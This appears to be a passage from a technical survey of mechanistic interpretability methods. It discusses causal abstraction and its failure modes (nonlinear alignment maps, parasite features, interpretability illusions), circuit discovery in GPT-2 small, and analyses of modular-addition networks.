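The researcher has to supply much more than a set of labels: the algorithm, the layers and tokens to search, and the kinds of translation to allow. Most studies allow only rotations, which assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly. A low IIA may therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the variable is somewhere else, that its encoding is nonlinear, or that training failed to find a good rotation. A high IIA supports the algorithm only over the alternatives that the researcher tested, and a flexible enough translation can produce a perfect score even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

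### One framework for many methods

To bring other methods of interpretability into the same formal language, Geiger and colleagues' 2023 theory paper describes each one as a test of some high-level model, often a very simple one:

| Method | High-level model | What a successful test establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Input → output | The model gives the same outputs as the network |
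| Patching to find a mediator | Input → mediator → output | The whole effect of a change in the input passes through the chosen activations |
| Erasing a concept | Input and an "erased or not" switch → output | Erasure harms the expected behaviour and leaves the rest alone |
| Circuit analysis | Input and a "cut or not" switch → output | The behaviour survives when the researcher cuts every connection outside the circuit |

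The high-level model for erasure has a variable for whether the concept has been erased, but none for the concept's value. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT, for instance, their experiment had no variable that could be set to "noun" or "verb", so it could not test what BERT does differently with each.

In this framework, probes and sparse autoencoders are ways of finding a translation. A linear probe picks out the directions that should correspond to a variable, and researchers can then test whether they do by swapping activations along them. A strict translation must lose no information, but no sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations perfectly, so any algorithm stated in terms of its features is an approximation.

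Steering fits least well. If swapping a variable has the predicted effect, we also know how to control the network through that variable, but being able to control the network through a variable doesn't mean that swapping it will have the predicted effect. Suppose the activations have the same component along some direction for every input. Swapping that component between two runs would change nothing, but adding to it might change the output a great deal. Someone could then steer the network with this direction even though the network doesn't use it to tell inputs apart.

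## Why a perfect match can still mislead

An IIA of 100% means that, after every swap, the network gave the output the algorithm predicts. The network may still not run the algorithm, because the researcher also chose or trained the alignment map, and the map can perform some of the computation that we credit to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm for the task the network solves. Later work found false matches even with simple linear maps.

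### Any algorithm fits if the map can be anything

The theorem concerns maps that turn each layer's activations into lists of the same length and can turn every list back into an activation. A rotation is one such map, but the theorem allows any other, however irregular. It says that some map makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts, provided that five assumptions hold:

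1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one. Texts qualify, because they are finite strings from a fixed vocabulary.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely have this property, if we ignore rounding.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer.
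4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The third assumption can fail in theory, because a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so some tokens might never get the highest score. In practice, language models seem able to produce all their tokens.

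To see how the proof works in a small case, suppose the algorithm has one inner variable, the layer has two coordinates, and the only inputs are A, B, C and D. The map gives A's activation the code (1, 1), B's the code (2, 2), and so on. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so a lookup table can convert the first one into the variable's value.

We then copy the first coordinate from B into A, which gives (2, 1). No input has this code, so we can choose which activation it stands for. We run the algorithm with the variable's value from B and everything else from A, then pick an activation that makes the network give the same answer. The third assumption guarantees that one exists. Once we have done this for all twelve mixed codes, every swap agrees with the algorithm. The same construction works for an infinite list of inputs, because there are more real numbers than inputs.

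The agreement tells us nothing about how the network computes its answers, since we had to run the algorithm ourselves to build the map.

### High scores on networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network. On the same-relation task, the algorithm that checks whether each pair matches fitted the first layer well and the third layer badly when the map was a rotation, as in the original study. With the nonlinear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the network compares the pairs. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

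The algorithm that stores the first object still scored only about 50%. The map was probably too small to learn the complicated function it needed. When the researchers trained it on 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it stayed below 55%.

They also tested Pythia language models on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But the nonlinear map reached an almost perfect IIA on untrained models of every size, including two sizes that fail the task even after training.

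Untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They can still score well because IIA measures accuracy only on runs with a swap, and in those runs the map determines the activation that the later layers receive.

For the largest model, a map with eight layers worked throughout training. Maps with one or two layers worked only later in training, and a rotation came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. A researcher might take this as a sign that the trained model encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but if we allow more complex maps, we have no principled way to weigh a higher IIA against the added complexity, a problem researchers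 never settled for probes either.

New inputs can expose some of these false matches. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the researchers found no map that worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the rotation scored fairly well.

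### Parasite features

Limiting the map to linear functions blocks the construction in the proof, but it doesn't prevent every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

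Suppose one coordinate of the activation is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, and the model writes "are" when that coordinate is positive. The extra neuron is −3 for masculine subjects and +3 for feminine ones. A researcher proposes an absurd algorithm that writes "is" after masculine subjects and "are" after feminine ones. The researcher looks for the algorithm's gender variable along the direction halfway between the two coordinates, at 45 degrees to each.

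The state for "man" extends −4/√2 along this direction, and the state for "woman" extends 2/√2. Copying the second value into the "man" run adds 3 to both coordinates:

| State | Number | Gender | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | −1 | −3 | is |
| "woman" | −1 | +3 | is |
| "man" with the 45-degree component from "woman" | +2 | 0 | are |

Gender now appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender. The reverse swap gives (−4, 0) and leaves the verb as "is", which the absurd algorithm also predicts. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The map uses one direction to tell the inputs apart and an unrelated direction to change the output.

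We can see how general the problem is by writing the swap of a single coordinate under a linear map as

$h' = h_b + \langle r,\ h_s - h_b\rangle\, w$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are again the base and source activations and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The map reads the difference between the runs along $r$ and writes it along $w$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction. Other invertible linear maps can read along one direction and write mostly along another.

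The theorem in the 2026 paper requires a direction that separates the inputs into two groups, with values above $\delta_{disc}$ in one group and below $-\delta_{disc}$ in the other. It also requires a steering direction, along which values above $\delta_{steer}$ produce one kind of output and values below $-\delta_{steer}$ produce the other. The two directions must not be parallel, and

$\frac{\varepsilon_{gap}}{\varepsilon_{spread}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{max} + \delta_{steer}}{2\,\delta_{disc}}$

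Here $\varepsilon_{gap}$ is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{max}$ is the largest value of any state along the steering direction, and $\varepsilon_{spread}$ is the largest difference within a group along the separating direction. The inequality ensures that the map can amplify differences between the groups enough to push every state across the threshold, without amplifying differences within a group enough to change the output.

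If the gender values in the example were −1 and +1, the 45-degree swap would move the number value only from −1 to 0. A map that reads gender and writes the same difference to number would move it to +1. A rotation can't amplify the change like this, so Sutter and colleagues need stricter conditions to prove that rotations can find parasites too. The example with −3 and +3 meets those conditions.

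The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary answers fit the algorithm, because it counts a swap within a group as correct when the output stays the same. The absurd algorithm would fail this check, since the model normally writes "is" after "woman". Parasites are more dangerous when the algorithm predicts the ordinary answers correctly. The paper's example is the carry digit in two-digit addition, a variable that other researchers had seriously proposed.

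### Finding parasites in trained models

Sutter and colleagues then looked for the gender parasite in Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, without adding a neuron to it. They used sentences with singular subjects, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and trained the map so that swapping in a feminine subject would make the model favour a plural verb. The map was a rotation followed by a linear stretch of two coordinates, one of which they swapped. They trained it on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 new ones.

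The swaps made the verb that the absurd algorithm predicts much more likely, and rotations alone had a weaker effect. In the best layer of another model, Qwen2-1.5b, the map raised the odds of the predicted verb form by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two had about the same effect (factors of 12 and 13), so rotations may find parasites there too, but the researchers didn't investigate further.

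They found another parasite in Llama 3.1 8B that let them change the model's judgement of a sentence's sentiment by swapping its topic between food and entertainment. For example, they trained the map so that copying the topic of a sentence about breakfast into "The concert was impressive and rewarding" would make the model more likely to call the sentiment negative. On average, such swaps raised the odds of the intended label 37-fold, even though none of the test words had appeared in training.

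They plotted the two stretched coordinates as a plane to check whether the gender feature was a parasite. They moved the states of randomly chosen prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed. Masculine and feminine subjects separated along one diagonal, while the verb changed from singular to plural along the perpendicular diagonal. In a genuine case, where the subject's number controlled the verb, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

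This diagnostic makes sense because changing a genuine variable should also change the value we read for it. If the direction we change is at right angles to the direction we read, we can change the output without changing the reading. However, unrelated directions need not be at right angles, so a parasite could pass this diagnostic. Sutter and colleagues treat right angles as one sign that the directions are unrelated. Another sign is that the concepts themselves are unrelated, as gender and number are in English verbs.

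### An earlier dispute about subspaces

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2023, which they called an interpretability illusion. It also combines two directions, one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that can affect the output but is dormant, meaning its value is the same for every input. If the first direction's value is −3 for one group of inputs and +3 for the other, and the dormant direction's value is always 0, then swapping values between the groups along a direction at 45 degrees to both changes the dormant value from 0 to 3 or −3. This may change the output. The intervention has then activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use to tell these inputs apart.

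Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they depend on a direction that later layers ignore. In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that a genuine variable can also lie partly along an ignored direction. (Atticus Geiger co-authored both papers.) Suppose an early layer writes a variable $v$ as $(v, v)$, but the next layer reads only the first number. The 45-degree direction captures the variable exactly, and swapping along it has the right effect, even though copying the second number changes nothing.

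We can tell this case from an illusion by copying only the part that later layers read. In Wu's case, the first number differs between the two runs, so copying it alone still works. In the illusion, the part that can affect the output is the same in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. The inert-neuron model also fails this test, because "man" and "woman" have the same value for number. The test is harder to apply when the model uses gender for some other purpose, such as choosing between "he" and "she", because later layers then read the gender direction too.

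Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions as a special case of parasite features. A parasite's steering direction needn't be dormant, and the model may use the separating direction elsewhere. They consider the combination unfaithful because the two directions are causally unrelated, even if later layers use both.

### Activations that no input produces

The swap in the inert-neuron model also produces a state, (2, 0), that no subject would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is common. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that enough coordinate swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found departures from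 natural activations when they patched average differences between groups, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and used Boundless DAS.

A shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't change the output of later layers. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ and the shift $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, the result is the same with or without $v$. The shift can still change the individual multiplications inside that step, so whether it is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

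Other shifts produce the expected output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural class A inputs activate only the first or the second unit, and natural class B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes made the network assign both kinds of class B input to class A. For one kind, this activated only the third unit, which no natural input activates, so the intervention's success provides little evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

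An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produced class A when a context value was below 0.75 and class C when it was above. Without the edit, the network produced class C only when the context value exceeded 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss the change.

One remedy is to train the alignment with a penalty for swapped activations that are far from natural ones that should have the same values for the algorithm's variables. In the Alpaca price-comparison experiment, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, alignments trained with such a penalty also worked better on classes absent from training. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller shifts reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

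Keeping activations natural doesn't rule out parasites either. In the inert-neuron model, a linear map could take the difference in gender and add all of it to gender and a third of it to number. Swapping "woman" into "man" would then add 6 to gender and 2 to number, giving (+1, +3). "Women" would produce exactly the same state, so the activation itself looks natural.

### Several explanations for one network

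Even a genuine match may not be the only one. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, several algorithms could pass the interchange tests, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the network.

Some of these matches are compatible, like the one-check and two-check algorithms for Alpaca. The problem is harder when two algorithms take different steps. For example, "(A and B) or (B and C)" always gives the same answer as "B and (A or C)", but the first computes two conjunctions and the second checks B separately.

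Sutter and colleagues trained one small network to store the inner variables of the first of these algorithms in its second layer, and another to store those of the second algorithm. When the map was limited to a rotation, the right algorithm fitted that layer perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one scored only about 0.75 in the first and 0.65 in the second. With a nonlinear map, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the first network, and both scored perfectly in the second. Limiting the map clearly helped to tell the algorithms apart, but the researchers had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own neurons, which is ideal for a linear method.

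### Rocks, walls and possible replies

Philosophers have debated a version of this problem about computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. A rock passes through a series of physical states, and we can label them in order with the states that any automaton would go through. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must have the same structure as the program. If they are right, we learn almost nothing about a system from the claim that it computes something.

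A common reply is that such labels describe only what happened once, while a system that really implements an automaton must also do the right thing in circumstances that didn't arise. Causal abstraction makes this requirement testable through interventions, whose effects labels invented for one run of a rock wouldn't predict. But the 2025 theorem shows that the requirement isn't strong enough on its own, because someone building an unrestricted map can account for those other circumstances in advance.

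Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that an explanation should also generalise and help us predict what the network will do. This is a good answer to a map that works like a lookup table, because we can't use a table built from known inputs to predict what will happen on others. The experiment with new names supports this answer. The answer is less effective against parasites, which worked on new sentences and even on new words in the sentiment task.

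Preferring simple maps and algorithms has the same weakness. It counts against the eight-layer map for an untrained Pythia model, but the map used to find the parasites was only slightly more complex than a rotation. Simplicity can help us choose among the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, if we can agree on how to measure it. A proof that only one set of variables could fit a network would remove those rivals, if its assumptions held for that network. But Sutter and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that even a unique match could be parasitic.

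To detect parasites, we need evidence about what the network does when no activations are swapped. We can ablate the proposed variable and check whether performance falls, as in amnesic probing. In the inert-neuron model, setting gender to 0 would leave every verb unchanged. This test can fail when other components compensate, and it doesn't apply to a task the model never performed, such as choosing verbs by gender. We can also trace the connections between the part that records the property and the part that produces the output. The inert neuron has no outgoing connections, so inspecting its weights would be enough to show that gender can't control the verb through it.

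## Circuits: tracing a behaviour to components and connections

Circuit researchers mainly trace the connections between a model's components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow behind several early studies. A researcher chooses a behaviour, writes prompts that produce it and picks a score to measure it. The researcher also decides what counts as a component, such as an attention head, a layer of neurons or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Patching then shows which components and connections the behaviour doesn't need, and the rest form the circuit. To test the circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and checks whether the model still produces the behaviour. This test doesn't show what each part of the circuit does, so the researcher has to work that out separately.

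### The effect of one component

The best-known example uses sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A common score is the logit difference

$D = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$

where a logit is the score that the model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Anything that raises both names equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next, cancels out.

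The researcher pairs this base prompt with a source prompt that has the same structure but no repeated name, such as "After Gary and Nora went to the park, Naomi gave a book to". The patching effect of a component $c$ is the average drop in the logit difference when its output comes from the source:

$\text{effect}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)}\left[D(b) - D(b \text{ with } c \text{ from } s)\right]$

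The sum runs over $N$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$. The effect is positive if the component normally favours "Mary" and negative if it favours "John". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" among the other names for this technique.

Patching one component at a time can miss what several components do together. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, patching each one separately changes nothing. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single patches can miss in an idealised case where the next step adds up weighted inputs. A cubic function of two components has ten terms, and single patches give no information about the three (30%) that multiply the components' values together. With five components, the share rises to 71%. Patching components jointly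 as well can recover these terms, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

### Patching connections and automating the search

A head can add to Mary's score directly, or it can change what a later head does. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these effects. To measure the direct effect of head A on head B, they take three steps:

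1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt with A's output from the source and every other head's output fixed at its base value. Record the input that B would receive.
3. Run it on the base prompt again, replacing only B's input with the recorded one, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Fixing the other heads means A can affect B only directly or through the neuron layers between them. The researcher starts with the heads that affect the output, then looks for the heads that affect those, working back towards the input.

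Conmy and colleagues automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it temporarily replaces one incoming connection with its value from the source prompt. It then deletes the connection for good if

$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{new}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current circuit and $H_{new}$ is the circuit without the connection. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

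The researchers tested ACDC on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks, and its results depended on the choice of metric. When the researchers used the logit difference in the indirect-object task, for example, ACDC missed heads that lower Mary's score, because removing those heads improves the circuit's result on that metric.

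Full patching requires a separate run for every component and prompt, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

$\text{effect}(c) \approx (c_b - c_s) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial c}$

where $c_b$ and $c_s$ are the component's activations on the base and source prompts. The gradient $\partial D / \partial c$ says how much the logit difference would change for a tiny change in each entry of the activation. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every component's effect.

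The estimate can be poor because swapping an activation is not a tiny change. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates for individual connections accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large. The logit difference followed a curve as the activation moved from base to source, so the slope at the start exaggerated the total change. A later variant reduces this error by using gradients from several points between base and source.

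### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object task was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Its average logit difference is 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes:

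| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find "went" and pass on where the first "John" was |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the final "to" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
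| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

They summarise the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Path patching identified the name movers, and further tests supported that label. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens a name mover promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

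They then investigated what the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) tell the name movers to avoid. It could be the name "John" or the position where "John" first appeared. They patched these heads' outputs from prompts with different names, a different order, or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

$D \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$

where $p$ is 1 if the position information is the original and −1 if it points to the other name's position. Similarly, $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore matters more. When both were reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". This is good evidence for the role of the S-inhibition heads, because the experiment changed the answer in the direction that the explanation predicts.

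### Three tests of the circuit, and the backup heads

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating every other head, using averages from prompts with three different names. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model $M$.

Faithfulness is measured by the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ between the logit difference of the model, $M$, and that of the circuit, $C$. The gap was 0.46, with the circuit achieving 87% of the model's logit difference. But a circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads had a smaller gap, 0.1, so faithfulness alone could not justify including the other 13.

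Completeness requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same set of heads $K$ is missing from both:

$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$

This gap should be small for every $K$. It was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads from the 26-head circuit, whereas the 13-head circuit failed these tests. But when they searched for the sets that made the gap largest, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The 26-head circuit must therefore leave out something the model can use.

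For minimality, each head $v$ has to make a difference once some other set of heads is missing:

$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$

Every head passed, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

The tests remove sets of heads because of the backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. One of the negative heads even began to favour the right name. From this ablation alone, a researcher would have concluded that the name movers were unimportant. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

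Some of the labels go beyond the evidence. Two of the eight backup heads attend equally to both names and one mostly copies the subject, so not all eight behave like name movers. The induction heads have the usual attention pattern, but here they pass on a position instead of predicting the next token, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. They also left the neuron layers in place without explaining them, although the model fails at the task when all of these layers after the first are ablated.

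The three-step algorithm fits only a narrow set of prompts. If we insert "Mary had a good day" just before John gives the book, both names occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer. The model preferred the wrong name on 23% of such prompts, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The circuit helped the researchers predict this weakness, although they admit that someone could have found it without the circuit. But the algorithm cannot explain why the model still preferred the right name on 77% of the prompts that repeated both names.

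### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% figure turned out to depend heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit by varying the ablation. They calculated the percentage of the logit difference recovered,

$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100$

Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Patching from single prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token instead of only the tokens outside the circuit's description. Miller and colleagues consider ablating connections at specific tokens the best match for the original hypothesis, but this method gave a median score well over 100%.

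Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives a score of 4/4.5, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues obtained much higher scores by calculating the percentages first. The scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a circuit can match the model on average while its logit difference is far too small on some prompts and far too large on others.

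Even in a network whose algorithm we know, which connections seem necessary can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from written code, that reports what share of the tokens so far are "x". One connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Patching it from another input changes nothing, so it seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the positions and breaks the calculation. ACDC had appeared to do badly on this network because Conmy and colleagues searched by patching but compared the result with the circuit required under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared it with the circuit required under patching, it matched perfectly.

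The two circuits explain different aspects of the behaviour, so neither is wrong. They differ because an ablation preserves whatever is constant across the replacement prompts. In the indirect-object task, mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses between names but not why it predicts a name at all.

### Modular addition

Researchers have explained much smaller networks more completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible inputs.

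The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding matrix represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. The attention heads and neurons then combine them. If we write $\theta$ for the first angle, $w_k a$, and $\phi$ for the second, $w_k b$, they use two identities from trigonometry:

$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$

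$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi$

This adds the two angles. Going past a full turn brings the angle back to the start, just as the sum returns to 0 at 113. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ a score close to

$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, while the right answer has a cosine of 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99. With equal weights, the five cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for this wrong one.

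Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights. The matrix from neurons to outputs was almost entirely a combination of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted function of $a+b$ explained over 90% of the variation in the neurons' activity along each direction. The formula for the scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

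Ablations supported the analysis of the weights. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the parts of the scores that belonged to the five frequencies reduced the loss (prediction error) by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than giving every answer equal probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas for their activity did not change accuracy.

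### Internal changes before test accuracy rises

The same network learned its training examples early but did badly on other inputs until around the 10,000th pass through the training data, when test accuracy rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to define two measures of what was happening inside the network before the rise:

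- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output scores. It falls as the trigonometric algorithm improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are missing. It rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall because the network was gradually building the general algorithm. Test loss fell suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed what remained of the memorised solution.

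These measures showed a change that accuracy did not, but calculating them required the frequencies used by the finished network. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the improvement would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that other networks solve modular addition differently. It calls the trigonometric algorithm the clock, because the algorithm adds angles as we do when we work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. The network must multiply values from the two inputs to do this, which attention can do.

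Their second algorithm, the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. All three sums are 6 on a 12-hour clock, and the midpoints are all on the line through 3 and 9. The network can therefore identify the sum by finding which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute, but no multiplication.

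The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. We can see this in the formulas for the scores:

$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$

$\text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks use several circles, which compensates for this because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

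Zhong and colleagues trained a standard transformer and one with constant attention weights, this time using remainders after division by 59. In the constant-attention network, but not the standard one, the right answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. With only one circle left intact in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. When the researchers gradually restored attention in other networks, the main algorithm changed from pizza to clock, and this change required more attention in wider networks.

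Both networks could answer every question correctly, so their answers alone would not reveal the difference. The full list of output scores would reveal it without any intervention, but only to someone who knew what pattern to look for.

Most of the networks used neither algorithm in this form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the others solved the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm that the different networks might share.

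### Causal scrubbing and two other tests

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test even if the researcher has misunderstood what its parts do. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests the interpretation. If an activation carries only the information the researcher claims, replacing it with the same component's activation from any other input that shares that information should not change the model's performance.

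Wang and colleagues had run a small experiment of this kind. They believed that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the position where the subject first appeared, but not the name itself. Patching these heads from prompts with a different name in the same position hardly changed the logit difference, but changing the position reduced it by nearly as much as changing the position information in the S-inhibition heads. Causal scrubbing applies such replacements to every part of a hypothesis at once. It also treats each path through the network separately, so a component that feeds two later components can send each a value from a different input.

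Causal abstraction, by contrast, tests swaps that should change the output. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared both approaches with a third, locally consistent abstraction. This one translates activations into the hypothesis's variables and checks each step separately, without following its effects to the output. Each test can accept a hypothesis that another rejects:

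| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step simply carries the whole input forward | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Includes invented steps that never affect the output | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Describes only one of two identical mechanisms whose results the network averages | Fails | Fails | Often passes |

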